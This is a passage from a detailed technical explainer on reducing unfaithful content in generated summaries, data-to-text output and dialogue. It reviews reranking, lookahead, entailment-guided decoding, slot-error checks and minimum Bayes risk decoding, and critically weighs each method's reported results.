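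The training labels are unreliable because they treat quantities in XSum references as verified. About 55% of the references contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain quantity words that also appear in the article. A reader may be able to infer some of the missing numbers, such as a count of people named separately, but many must have no support at all. HERMAN may therefore learn partly to recognize what a BBC journalist would write.

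The automatic evaluation uses only ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference summary. When HERMAN reranked summaries from BART, ROUGE-1 precision (the share of the summary's words that are in the reference) rose from 41.5 to 43.5, but recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the summary) fell from 49.6 to 47.9. F1, which combines the two, rose only from 44.6 to 44.8. Picking the shortest candidate gave a higher F1, 45.4, but those summaries contained only 0.69 quantities on average. HERMAN's choices contained 0.92, slightly more than the 0.89 in BART's original choices, so HERMAN did not avoid wrong numbers by choosing summaries with fewer numbers.

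In a small human test, three volunteers saw 37 pairs of summaries that were nearly identical except for one quantity, and chose the more faithful summary in each pair. They all agreed on 19 pairs, favoring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in seven. In the other 18, the majority favored HERMAN's choice nine times and the original nine times. If neither method were better, a split at least as uneven as 12 to seven would occur by chance about 36% of the time, so the test is very weak evidence that HERMAN's choices are more faithful.

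The volunteers saw the reference summary as well as the article, so they could count a quantity as faithful even if only the reference supported it. Even so, at least two volunteers judged both summaries equally unfaithful in 21 trials. In one case, the article reported that a company's shares fell by more than 5%. The original summary gave the fall as 6%, and HERMAN's choice gave it as 7%. Reranking could not produce the right number because neither candidate had it.

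### Making better candidates

One way around this limit is to edit the summary and add the edited versions to the pool. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this for names and quantities. If a summary contains a name or quantity that the source lacks, the system creates new candidates by replacing it with each item of the same type in the source, such as one person's name with another's. A classifier then scores these candidates along with the original, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

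Chen and colleagues found that ordinary entailment models did not work well for this choice, because the candidates differ by only a few words. They trained their own classifier on XSum references whose names and quantities all appear in the article, paired with altered copies. This filter avoids much of HERMAN's labeling problem. Part of the training objective compares the scores of the faithful version, $\hat{y}_+$, and the altered one, $\hat{y}_-$:

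$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max(0,\ \hat{y}_- - \hat{y}_+ + \gamma)$$

The penalty is zero only when the faithful version scores higher by at least the margin γ. This trains the model to rank close alternatives, as reranking requires.

On summaries from BART, the system changed 13.3% of its outputs. The automatic evidence was modest: among those changed summaries, the FEQA question-answering score rose from 22.5% to 25.6%. Human experts saw a much larger effect in a sample of 95:

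| Expert judgment of changed summaries | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Adds something absent from the source | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Misrepresents something in the source | 1.7% | 29.1% |

This is strong evidence that the edits help, and the automatic score understated the gain in this case. But the system leaves most summaries unchanged, so the improvement amounts to about five in every hundred BART summaries.

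The last row of the table shows a drawback: when the source contains no correct replacement, the system may insert a wrong one. BART wrote that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died at the age of 87, which was true but not in the article, and the system changed 87 to 39. Readers who care about truth as well as faithfulness would prefer BART's version.

The method also can fix only a narrow range of errors. It would miss candidate B's error because the town hall does appear in the Harwick notice. It would flag the £200,000 in candidate C, but the notice contains no other sum of money to replace it with. On outputs from four older summarizers, the classifier's warnings were right 80% to 88% of the time, but it found only 38% to 62% of the unfaithful summaries. The share was lowest for the only pretrained model, whose errors less often involved names and numbers.

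### Combining several scorers

Wan and colleagues reranked beams of ten BART summaries with four general scorers. Two of them, FactCC and QuestEval, use entailment and question answering. DAE checks whether the source supports the grammatical links between words in a summary, and BS-Fact measures how closely each summary word matches something in the source. They also combined the four into a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human faithfulness labels. Ranking XSum summaries by each scorer in turn gave these averages:

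| Ranked by | FactCC (higher is better) | DAE errors (lower is better) | QuestEval (higher is better) | BS-Fact (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search order | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 | 89.5 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 | 89.4 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 | 89.5 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 | 89.6 |
| BS-Fact | 22.1 | 56.3 | 38.0 | 90.2 |
| All four combined | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 | 89.8 |

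Ranking by FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score but left the other three metrics unchanged. At least one of them should have improved if the summaries had become much more faithful, so most of the gain looks like a better fit to FactCC. The results for BS-Fact are more encouraging, because ranking by it also reduced the errors DAE detected by seven points and raised QuestEval slightly.

The combined scorer improves every column, but it contains all four scorers, so none of them is an independent check. Human labels from the FRANK benchmark provide some outside support. The combined scorer's partial correlation with them was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for BS-Fact, the best single scorer. That is still a weak correlation for a system that has to choose among similar summaries.

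### Checking before the summary is finished

Wan and colleagues also tested lookahead, which scores a draft of the whole summary before choosing each token. In a simplified form that uses one draft per token, the value of adding token $y_t$ is:

$$f(y_t)=\log P(y_{1:t}\mid x)+w\cdot h(\text{draft},x)$$

Here *h* is the BS-Fact score of the completed draft and *w* sets its influence. The draft matters because scorers are designed for whole summaries. With greedy search on XSum, scoring only the unfinished text lowered the DAE error rate from 65.4% to 64.1%, while scoring full drafts lowered it to 60.5%.

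Crowdworkers compared the methods on 200 articles from each dataset. They also picked the most and least informative of five summaries, and a method's informativeness is the percentage of times they picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst:

| Method | XSum, no factual error | XSum, major error | CNN/DailyMail, no factual error | Informativeness, XSum | Informativeness, CNN/DailyMail |
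|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| With reranking | 49.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| With lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 98.5% | 17.7 | 31.0 |

CNN/DailyMail leaves almost no room for improvement. On XSum, reranking produced 12 more error-free summaries out of 200, which is promising but could be partly luck. Lookahead produced 26 more, which is harder to attribute to luck. Raters also found its summaries clearly more informative, so it did not succeed by writing vague ones, although they agreed rather poorly on informativeness.

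People found lookahead more faithful than reranking, even though reranking raised the FactCC score on XSum by 17 points and lookahead raised it by less than half a point. Reranking also has the higher average across all four automatic scores, because its scorer contains the same four measures.

Some of the lookahead gain may come from copying the article. On the XSum articles in the human test, lookahead summaries were about 7% less abstractive than those from beam search, while the share without errors was 30% higher in relative terms. Copying alone seems unlikely to explain a gain that large, but only a comparison with an ordinary model that copies as much could show whether it does. Lookahead was also slower, taking three seconds per summary compared with 0.77 for reranking, even though it drafted continuations for only the five most probable tokens at each step.

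### Entailment inside beam search

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, apply the same idea with an entailment model. Once a partial summary has reached a minimum length, each step works as follows:

1. For each of the *B* partial summaries in the beam, take the 2*B* most probable next tokens.
2. Complete each of these continuations by greedy search, with extra attention to source words related to the text so far.
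3. Compute the probability that the source entails each completed draft.
4. Combine this with the token's probability, add the result to the partial summary's running total, and keep the best *B*.

The combined value uses a weight α, which they set to 0.8:

$$P_{\text{combined}}=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{model}}+\alpha\,P_{\text{entail}}$$

(Their pseudocode swaps the two weights, but this version fits their explanation that a higher α makes the output more faithful.)

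Suppose that after "Roof repairs will shut Harwick", the model gives the wrong word, "town", a probability of 0.5 and the correct word, "library", 0.4. If the draft that continues with "town hall" has an entailment probability of 0.1 and the one with "library" has 0.9, the combined values are 0.18 and 0.80. The search then ranks "library" higher, before the wrong word can affect the rest of the sentence. With a beam of five, though, each step can require 50 drafts and 50 entailment checks.

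One article described a car accident involving the tennis player Venus Williams in which another person died. All five summaries in the beam said that Williams had died when α was zero, but none did when α was 0.8.

The overall automatic results are much weaker. On XSum, the untrained version of SummaC rose from −0.36 to between −0.29 and −0.28, but the trained version barely changed, a question-answering score fell slightly, and FactCC rose with one version of the method and fell with the other. SummaC itself relies on entailment, so it is not a very independent check here. On CNN/DailyMail, both versions of the method did worse than ordinary beam search on all four scores. Sridhar and Visser respond that the automatic scores are unreliable, and they base their argument on human ratings.

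Four annotators rated 50 summaries per method for faithfulness on a scale from one to five. The entailment method averaged 3.48 and ordinary beam search 3.37. Sridhar and Visser report a statistically significant advantage for the entailment method over two other methods for reducing hallucinations, but they don't report one over beam search, which also outscored those two methods. Their claim that the entailment method consistently improves faithfulness is stronger than this evidence supports.

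A weak entailment signal may be part of the problem. On 2,000 XSum training examples, the entailment model gave an average entailment probability of 0.24 to references with unsupported names or other entities, and only 0.43 to those without. A search that gives this signal 80% of the weight will often choose candidates based on noise.

### Best-of-N with large language models

All these experiments used summarizers that are now several generations old. Current models write much more fluently, but people still find faults in their summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human reference summaries with outputs from five large language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Annotators rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on five-point scales, although they found GPT's and Claude's more coherent.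 The gap grew with newly written human summaries that the models could not have seen in training. A reranker could still help if the models' other samples include more faithful summaries.

Recent work on best-of-N selection does not always measure faithfulness separately. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tries to identify the best sample early in decoding and includes summarization among its tasks. Volunteers rate each summary for fluency, coherence, consistency with the source and relevance, and the final score averages the four ratings. A method could therefore raise its score by choosing better-written summaries, even if they were no more faithful.

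*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) measures how often a scorer picks the summary with the higher true score, as well as correlation, which suits reranking better than correlation alone. Its scorers include an entailment-based fact checker and language model prompts, with separate ratings for faithfulness and coverage of the key points. Rating both guards against choosing an accurate summary that leaves out key points.

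A better summarizer also changes how much selection helps. Suppose 90% of candidates are faithful and the scorer, as before, passes 90% of faithful texts and 30% of unfaithful ones. With a large pool of independent candidates, reranking would cut unfaithful outputs from 10% to 3.6%. But the errors that remain in good summaries are probably subtler, and *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) notes that language-model evaluators still miss a large portion of errors. If the scorer passed 80% of unfaithful summaries, even an unlimited pool would cut unfaithful outputs only to 9%.

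## How are data-to-text and dialogue outputs reranked?

Systems that turn structured data into text also omit and invent facts, but their errors are easier to check than a summarizer's. A typical input is a meaning representation, which lists attributes, or slots, with their values. Suppose a dialogue system has to describe this invented restaurant:

> name: The Copper Pot; type: restaurant; food: Italian; price: cheap; area: riverside; family-friendly: no

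The text must express these six values and nothing else. A summarizer has to decide what to mention, but in the data-to-text datasets below someone has already made that choice, so leaving out a value is an error. A checker can look for each value in turn without first interpreting a long document.

The methods below date from 2015 to 2023 and used generators much smaller than today's large language models, so their error rates don't describe current systems. Most of the checks could still work with any generator, because they need only the input and the finished text.

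### Slot error rate

The slot error rate counts the mistakes in a text and divides them by the number of values in the input:

$$\text{SER}=\frac{\text{missing}+\text{added}+\text{wrong}}{\text{number of input values}}$$

Here are three possible descriptions of the Copper Pot:

| Text | Missing | Added | Wrong | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Copper Pot is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river, for adults only. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
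| The Copper Pot is a cheap French restaurant by the river with live music. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The Copper Pot is an Italian restaurant. | 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last text is faithful, since the input supports all of it, but it gets the same score as a text that states the wrong cuisine and mentions music that isn't in the input. Slot error rate measures completeness and faithfulness together, so only the separate counts show whether a system's output contains unsupported claims.

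Definitions of the error rate also differ. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) counts missing and redundant slots, then multiplies the resulting rate by a large constant and subtracts it from each candidate's score. It finds the slots by exact matching, which fails for a value like "family-friendly: no" because no fixed word expresses it. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, count missing, incorrect and repeated values. By their definition, the live music isn't an error, and the second text scores 33%.

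A low slot error rate can still affect many texts. If each text has six values and no text has more than one mistake, a rate of 1% could mean a mistake in 6% of the texts.

### Penalizing candidates in the beam

Dušek and Jurčíček (2016), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*, introduced TGen, a generator that replaces exact matching with a trained classifier. For every slot and value in the training data, the classifier decides whether a candidate expresses it. This gives a row of ones and zeros, *c*(*y*), and the input gives another, *c*(*x*). The number of positions where the two rows differ, their Hamming distance *d*, becomes a penalty:

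$$\text{score}(y)=\log P(y\mid x)-100\cdot d\big(c(y),c(x)\big)$$

If the classifier makes no mistakes, the second Copper Pot text has a distance of three because it omits "family-friendly: no" and "Italian" and adds "French". The live music does not increase the distance unless the training data had a slot for it. The weight of 100 is so large on a logarithmic scale that the generator's probabilities mainly affect the ranking of texts with equal distances.

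Dušek and Jurčíček trained TGen on fewer than 200 restaurant inputs and counted the errors in 42 outputs by hand. There were 37 errors with greedy search and 32 with ordinary beam search. With reranking, the count fell as the beam grew, to 27 with a beam of five, 21 with a beam of ten and 19 with a beam of 100. In one case, reranking corrected a beam search output that described a French restaurant as serving Italian food. The sample was small, and the developers counted the errors themselves.

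The classifier often raises false alarms when it judges a text on its own. Dušek and Kasner (2020) tested it on TGen's outputs for E2E, a larger restaurant dataset, in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*. The classifier flagged every text that contained an error, but only 12% of the texts it flagged had one. It can still help with reranking, because a false alarm raised for every candidate adds the same penalty to each and leaves their order unchanged.

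Juraska, Karagiannis and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation*, use a slot aligner instead of a classifier. It looks for phrases that can express each value, using a phrase list, hand-written rules and a database of related words, so that "pasta" can count as Italian food. With *N* slots in the input, $N_u$ of them not found in the text and $N_o$ extra ones in the text, the system multiplies a candidate's probability score by:

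$$s_{\text{align}}=\frac{N}{(N_u+1)(N_o+1)}$$

The complete Copper Pot text gets a factor of 6, and the short one, which is missing three values, gets 6/4 = 1.5. The short text therefore ranks higher if the generator's score for it is more than four times as high. With TGen's penalty, the short text would almost never rank higher.

Juraska and colleagues pooled ten candidates from each of three neural networks and entered the system in a public competition on E2E. Crowdworkers ranked it first of about 20 systems for quality, which covered grammar and adequacy, and second for naturalness. There was no version without the reranker, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the reranker contributed. The full system failed on 0.97% of slots in the test set, while the best of its three networks failed on 0.25%. That network's candidates were in the pool, so the system seems to have failed to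 select many of the better texts.

### A classifier trained on artificial errors

Phrase lists and rules need work for every new subject. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, avoid this in their system, DataTuner, by training a classifier on errors that they create automatically. For each correct pair of data and text, they make four faulty versions:

- They delete the shortest sentence (omission).
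- They repeat a sentence (repetition).
- They insert a sentence from another example (hallucination).
- They replace a value in the text with another value from the same data (value error).

DataTuner uses a classifier trained to distinguish incorrect text from correct text. It generates five candidates by beam search and ranks those the classifier labels "accurate" first, using the generator's probabilities to break ties.

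On artificial errors like those in its training data, the classifier reached F1 scores of 97% to 98%. Harkous and colleagues then compared DataTuner with and without reranking on four datasets. WebNLG consists of facts from an encyclopedic database, ViGGO of dialogue about video games, and LDC2017T10 of graphs that represent the meaning of sentences. The fourth is a cleaned version of E2E. Crowdworkers judged 150 texts per dataset against a human-written reference:

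| Dataset | Accurate according to the classifier | Accurate according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| LDC2017T10 | 70.5% → 81.8% | 77.3% → 78.0% |
| WebNLG | 81.4% → 91.7% | 80.0% → 84.0% |
| ViGGO | 92.8% → 97.2% | 82.7% → 86.0% |
| Cleaned E2E | 99.0% → 99.3% | 90.7% → 92.0% |

The classifier's figures are bound to rise, because the system uses the same classifier to choose the texts. Crowdworkers saw much less improvement on the first two datasets. On LDC2017T10, the classifier's figure rose by more than 11 points, but crowdworkers judged only one more text out of 150 to be accurate. Across all four datasets, they judged 14 more texts out of 600 to be accurate after reranking. Accuracy rose on every dataset, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small.

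Harkous and colleagues also report that DataTuner beat earlier systems on this human measure by 5 to 40 points. The largest gain was on WebNLG, from 44% to 84%. DataTuner reached 80% there without reranking, so 36 of the 40 points came from a better generator.

The measured effect of reranking on ViGGO depends on the scorer. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 74.5% according to hand-written rules, a second automatic check, but rose according to the classifier. Two of the developers labeled 120 ViGGO texts by hand, and the classifier matched their labels 92.5% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the rules. The crowdworkers' results also slightly favor the classifier's version.

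### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner use an ordinary entailment model with no training on the task. They first turn each item in the data into a simple sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub." The model then runs in two directions:

- With the generated text as the premise and one fact as the hypothesis, it tests whether the text expresses that fact. A failure means an omission.
- With all the facts together as the premise and the generated text as the hypothesis, it tests whether the data supports the text. A failure means an addition.

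In one data-to-text example, the input facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.04 | omitted |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.97 | expressed |
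| Both facts | Generated text | 0.11 | something added |

If the data lists the Copper Pot as Italian and the text calls it French, entailment should fail in both directions, because the text doesn't entail that it is Italian and the data doesn't entail that it is French. For summaries, only entailment from the source to the summary tests faithfulness, since a summary is supposed to leave things out.

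The method also gives a single number that could rank candidates, the lowest of all these entailment probabilities. With facts $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and text *y*:

$$\text{confidence}(y)=\min\Big(P_{\text{entail}}(f_{1:N},\,y),\ \min_i P_{\text{entail}}(y,\,f_i)\Big)$$

For the Blue Spice text, this is 0.04. Dušek and Kasner suggest using the method for reranking but tested it only for evaluating finished outputs. On E2E, its "correct" or "faulty" labels matched those of a hand-written script 93.3% of the time. On WebNLG, it agreed with crowdworkers' ratings a little over 75% of the time. They re-examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged the entailment model right in 45 for E2E and 42 for WebNLG, so its real accuracy is probably higher.

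The model's mistakes often involve values that need interpretation. It rejected "cheap" for a price of less than £20, and "adult-only" for "family-friendly: no". It might therefore reject the first Copper Pot text, the only one of the three that is fully correct.

### Using the generator's attention

Juraska and Walker developed a method that needs no separate checker, SeA-GuiDe. Their generators, T5 and BART, have an encoder that reads the data and a decoder that writes the text. At each step, cross-attention weights determine how much each input token influences the next word. SeA-GuiDe uses three patterns in these weights to track which slots a candidate has expressed:

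1. In the decoder's lowest layer, a very high weight on an input token usually means that the decoder has just copied it. SeA-GuiDe records the slot as definitely mentioned.
2. In the lower half of the layers, a moderately high average weight often means that the decoder is about to paraphrase the value. SeA-GuiDe records the slot as probably mentioned.
3. If a slot still receives attention when the decoder is about to end the text, the decoder has probably left it out. SeA-GuiDe then deletes any "probable" mention of it.

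It selects the candidate with the fewest apparent errors from a beam of ten. Juraska and Walker compared it with reranking by an improved slot aligner, which took them dozens of hours to write. These are the slot error rates for the smallest T5 model (MultiWOZ contains dialogues on several subjects, such as restaurants):

| Dataset | Greedy search | Beam search | SeA-GuiDe | Slot aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
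| ViGGO | 1.65% | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| E2E | 1.60% | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| MultiWOZ | 1.15% | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |

On E2E, ordinary beam search made more errors than greedy search, but reranking removed nearly all of them. In almost every beam, the generator must have ranked a text without detectable errors too low, and reranking works very well in that situation.

The slot aligner produced all the error rates in the table, so the last column is circular in the same way as DataTuner's classifier scores. SeA-GuiDe's column is better evidence because SeA-GuiDe doesn't use the aligner to choose outputs. Annotators also confirmed 95% to 100% of the errors that the aligner reported in a sample of outputs. But that sample came from models with relatively high error rates, and the aligner is most likely to miss the errors that remain after it has reranked the outputs.

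These rates don't cover invented content. The aligner counts only missing, wrong and repeated values, and Juraska and Walker say that SeA-GuiDe cannot detect arbitrary hallucinations because there is no reason to expect them to produce a recognizable pattern in the model's attention to the input. Neither method would detect an invented claim that the Copper Pot has live music. SeA-GuiDe also handles yes-or-no slots poorly. In one example, it accepted a text saying that a game was unavailable on Linux when the data listed it as available.

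### Scoring unfinished text

The methods so far wait for complete candidates. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, check the text after every token instead. Their critic is a classifier that estimates the probability that the text so far matches the data. By Bayes' rule, the generator's probability for a token and the critic's probability can be multiplied, and on a logarithmic scale this becomes a sum:

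$$\text{score}(y_i)=\log P(y_i\mid y_{1:i-1},x)+\lambda\,\log P(\text{match}\mid y_{1:i},x)$$

The weight λ was 0.25 on WebNLG. As in Sridhar and Visser's entailment search, a word that fits the input can outrank a wrong word to which the generator gives a slightly higher probability, but here the critic doesn't need a completed draft. To save time, the critic checks only the five most probable tokens at each step, so it can't select a correct word to which the generator gives a very low probability. It is also unreliable on the first few words, so its weight rises gradually over the first five tokens.

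Earlier attempts to score unfinished text had little success. In summarization, scoring unfinished summaries helped much less than scoring a draft of the whole summary, and Harkous and colleagues gained almost nothing by applying their classifier at every step. Those scorers were built for complete texts, but Lango and Dušek train their critic on unfinished ones. Every opening of a correct text is a positive example, and in the simplest version, they create a negative example by replacing the opening's last word with a random one.

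Five experts compared the outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs without knowing which system had written them:

| Decoding | Major hallucination | Minor hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 40% | 22% | 25% |
| Critic trained on random wrong words | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| Critic trained on a general language model's words | 29% | 18% | 23% |
| Critic trained on the generator's own likely words | 37% | 22% | 26% |

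A drop of ten texts in 100 could be partly chance. Omissions fell as well, so the first critic didn't reduce hallucinations simply by making the generator include less information. Scores on an entailment check based on Dušek and Kasner's method rose by only 1.4 points, from 84.1% to 85.5%. Unlike with DataTuner, the gain was larger in the human evaluation than on the automatic measure.

Random words make better negative examples for training the critic than the generator's own likely mistakes, perhaps partly because many of those "mistakes" are correct. For a ship 125.8 metres long, the negative examples include "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m", only because the reference text mentions the engine first. A critic trained on such examples learns to penalize true statements.

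The approach was less reliable on OpenDialKG, a dataset of conversations. The simplest critic raised the entailment score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but three of the five versions lowered it. Lango and Dušek didn't compare the critic with a reranker for finished candidates, so we don't know which works better with the same generator. Both the critic and SeA-GuiDe need access to the generator's internal values, so neither works with a model that returns only finished text.

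### What a dialogue response has to match

A dialogue system may have to follow a meaning representation, a persona or a passage of background knowledge. These impose different requirements:

| Source | Must the response express all of it? | May the response add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning representation | yes | no |
| Persona | no | yes, unless it contradicts the persona |
| Knowledge passage | no | no |

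Rerankers use the entailment model differently for each type of input. With a meaning representation, they check entailment in both directions between the representation and the output. With a persona, only a contradiction counts as a failure, so "neutral" is acceptable. With a knowledge passage, "neutral" also counts as a failure, because it means that the response contains something unsupported.

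### Avoiding contradictions with a persona

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, wanted to stop a chatbot from contradicting its persona, a short description of its character with sentences such as "I love country music." They had crowdworkers identify the main fact in each persona sentence, such as "I, have pet, dog", and used these facts to build a dataset of about 310,000 training pairs of sentences. Sentences with the same fact count as entailment, and those with conflicting facts count as contradiction.

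The new data was necessary because one entailment model labeled only 46.4% of test pairs correctly after training on an older dataset based on image captions, compared with 85.7% after training on the new data. The definition of contradiction is broader than in logic. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" count as contradictory because the same person is unlikely to say both.

The chatbot in the study doesn't write new text but chooses from existing utterances. The reranker lowers the score $s_i$ of any utterance that seems to contradict the persona:

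$$s_i'=s_i-\lambda\,(s_1-s_k)\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the model's highest confidence in a contradiction with any persona sentence, or zero if it predicts none. The original scores of the first and *k*-th candidates are $s_1$ and $s_k$. Welleck and colleagues set λ to 1 and *k* to 10. With these settings, if the model is certain that the top candidate contradicts the persona, its score drops to that of the tenth candidate.

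In their automatic tests, the chatbot chose from 31 utterances, ten of which contradicted the persona. Reranking reduced the share of contradictory choices from 32.5% to 9.0% for possessions, from 17.6% to 4.1% for likes and dislikes, and from 8.0% to 5.7% for personal attributes. These tests favor the method because their contradictions come from the same labeled facts and rules as the entailment model's training data.

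People then held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked its contradictions. The share of contradictory utterances fell from 23% to 19%. After a statistical correction for how strict each annotator was, the figures were 25% and 16%, with standard deviations of 8 and 6 points. The share of utterances marked as consistent with the persona also rose, so the drop in contradictions wasn't just due to more small talk. The improvement is plausible but much smaller than in the automatic tests.

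### Staying within a knowledge passage

*Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) uses Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one speaker answers with the help of Wikipedia passages. The human responses are poor examples of faithfulness. An entailment model judged that the passage supported only 23% of them, and 44% used the first person, often to share opinions or experiences.

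Rashkin and colleagues measured whether the source passage entails a response, what share of the response's words come from the passage, and whether the response avoids the first person. They put labels based on these measures, such as "entailed" or "not entailed", in front of each training example so that the model learned what each label meant, then always supplied the labels for faithful responses when generating. Separately, they tried resampling, which draws up to ten responses and stops at the first one that passes all three tests. Q², a question-answering scorer, is another way to check such responses.

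Raters scored 100 responses from each version of T5 on a scale from one to five:

| Version | Entailed, according to the model | Human rating for faithfulness | Human rating for relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 45.1% | 3.66 | 4.84 |
| Resampling | 74.7% | 4.14 | 4.77 |
| Labels | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.66 |
| Both | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.82 |

Resampling alone helped, but the labels helped more. A model trained mostly on chatty responses may produce no suitable response in ten attempts, and the labels make each attempt more likely to succeed.

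The labels also made replies less relevant. When one speaker said they had no sense of balance and found even cycling hard, a smaller model with labels replied that people also use unicycles for activities similar to mountain biking. This reply was supported by the passage but hardly addressed the remark.

Adding resampling to the labels raised the entailment rate by another five points, but the human faithfulness rating fell from 4.64 to 4.42, a statistically significant difference. Rashkin and colleagues describe the two versions as nearly equal in faithfulness and point to the better relevance score, but even if the two are equal, raters did not find the responses with the higher entailment rate more faithful.

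## What does agreement among samples add?

The rerankers described so far compare each candidate with its input. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead compares each candidate with the model's other samples for the same input and returns the one that agrees with them most. If the model invents a detail in only one of many samples, the others won't contain it, so a summary without that detail should score higher.

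### From expected utility to a vote

MBR decoding needs a utility function *u*(*h*, *y*), which measures how good candidate *h* would be if *y* were the ideal summary. Word overlap between the two texts is a simple example. Nobody knows the ideal summary, so the method relies on the model's own probabilities. It treats every possible summary *y* as the ideal one with probability *P*(*y* | *x*), which gives candidate *h* an expected utility of:

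$$U(h)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,u(h,y)$$

The method returns the candidate with the highest expected utility. ("Risk" means expected loss, and minimizing it is the same as maximizing expected utility.)

Suppose the utility is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others. Every term except *y* = *h* is then zero, so the expected utility is *P*(*h* | *x*), and the method picks the most probable text, which is also what beam search looks for. With a less strict utility, similar texts raise one another's expected utility. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that this protects against odd outputs. A translation model's most probable output is often an empty text, which has low expected utility because it has almost nothing in common with the many translations that share the rest of the probability.

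No system can sum over every possible summary. Instead, it draws *N* samples from the model and takes an average:

$$\hat U(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(h,y_j)$$

A text that is twice as probable is sampled about twice as often, so the average needs no further weights. The samples $y_j$ act as pseudo-references, replacing human-written references.

If the same *N* samples serve as candidates and pseudo-references, the system makes *N*² comparisons. That is 900 for the 30 samples in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) and 164,025 for the 405 in Eikema and Aziz's largest test of this kind. The two sets can differ in size. Eikema and Aziz got better automatic scores with 1,005 candidates and only 100 pseudo-references, which took 100,500 comparisons. They also tried using a fast utility to discard weak candidates before applying a slower one to the rest.

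The document *x* affects the result only through the samples. The utility compares two generated texts, so it cannot detect when the document does not support a claim they share.

### Isolated and shared inventions

Suppose a model generates five summaries of the Harwick notice. Three include the invented price of £200,000, like candidate C, and two are correct, like candidate A. The utility is 1 if two summaries agree about the price and 0 if they don't. Each summary also counts as one of its own pseudo-references, so agreement is 3/5 for the false version and 2/5 for the true one. A source scorer gives the false version 0.4 and the true one 0.9. The system combines the two numbers in a weighted average:

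| Version | Agreement | Source score | Combined, weight 0.75 on agreement | Combined, weight 0.5 on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (invented price) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| True (no price) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.65 |

With a weight of 0.75 on agreement, the false version ranks higher even though the source scorer gives the true one a clearly higher score. The true version ranks higher only if the weight is below about 0.71. If only one of the five samples contained the price, agreement would be 0.2 for the false version and 0.8 for the true one, and the true version would rank higher at any weight.

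The usefulness of agreement therefore depends on how often a model repeats its errors. Recent figures come from question answering, where the model has no document to work from. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) asked models each factual question three times. Among the questions a model got wrong all three times, Qwen2.5 7B gave the same wrong answer at least twice for 59% to 77%, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 62% to 67%. For example, a model asked which sport Masahito Noto plays answered "baseball" all three times, but he plays football.

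Darshan and colleagues then tested whether disagreement among samples could separate wrong answers from correct ones. They used AUC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher disagreement score than a correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen and Llama, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.95 when the wrong answers varied across samples but only 0.40 to 0.55 when they repeated. Much of this gap comes from the method, since they used agreement to sort the errors into these two groups. But a smaller gap remained when they measured variation in two other ways.

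These percentages may not hold for summarization, where the model can read the answer in the source. But a summarizer trained on XSum has learned to add plausible details and could easily add the same one to several samples. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors that recur across samples "stubborn hallucinations". *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that measuring a model's uncertainty cannot address them, and suggests checking the text against outside knowledge. In summarization, the summary can be checked against the source document, which is a good reason to combine agreement with a source score.

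Samples from a second model might also help. Darshan and colleagues found 347 questions that two models, LLaDA and Dream, both got wrong. For 181 of them, LLaDA repeated one wrong answer while Dream's wrong answers varied.

### Why more samples may not help

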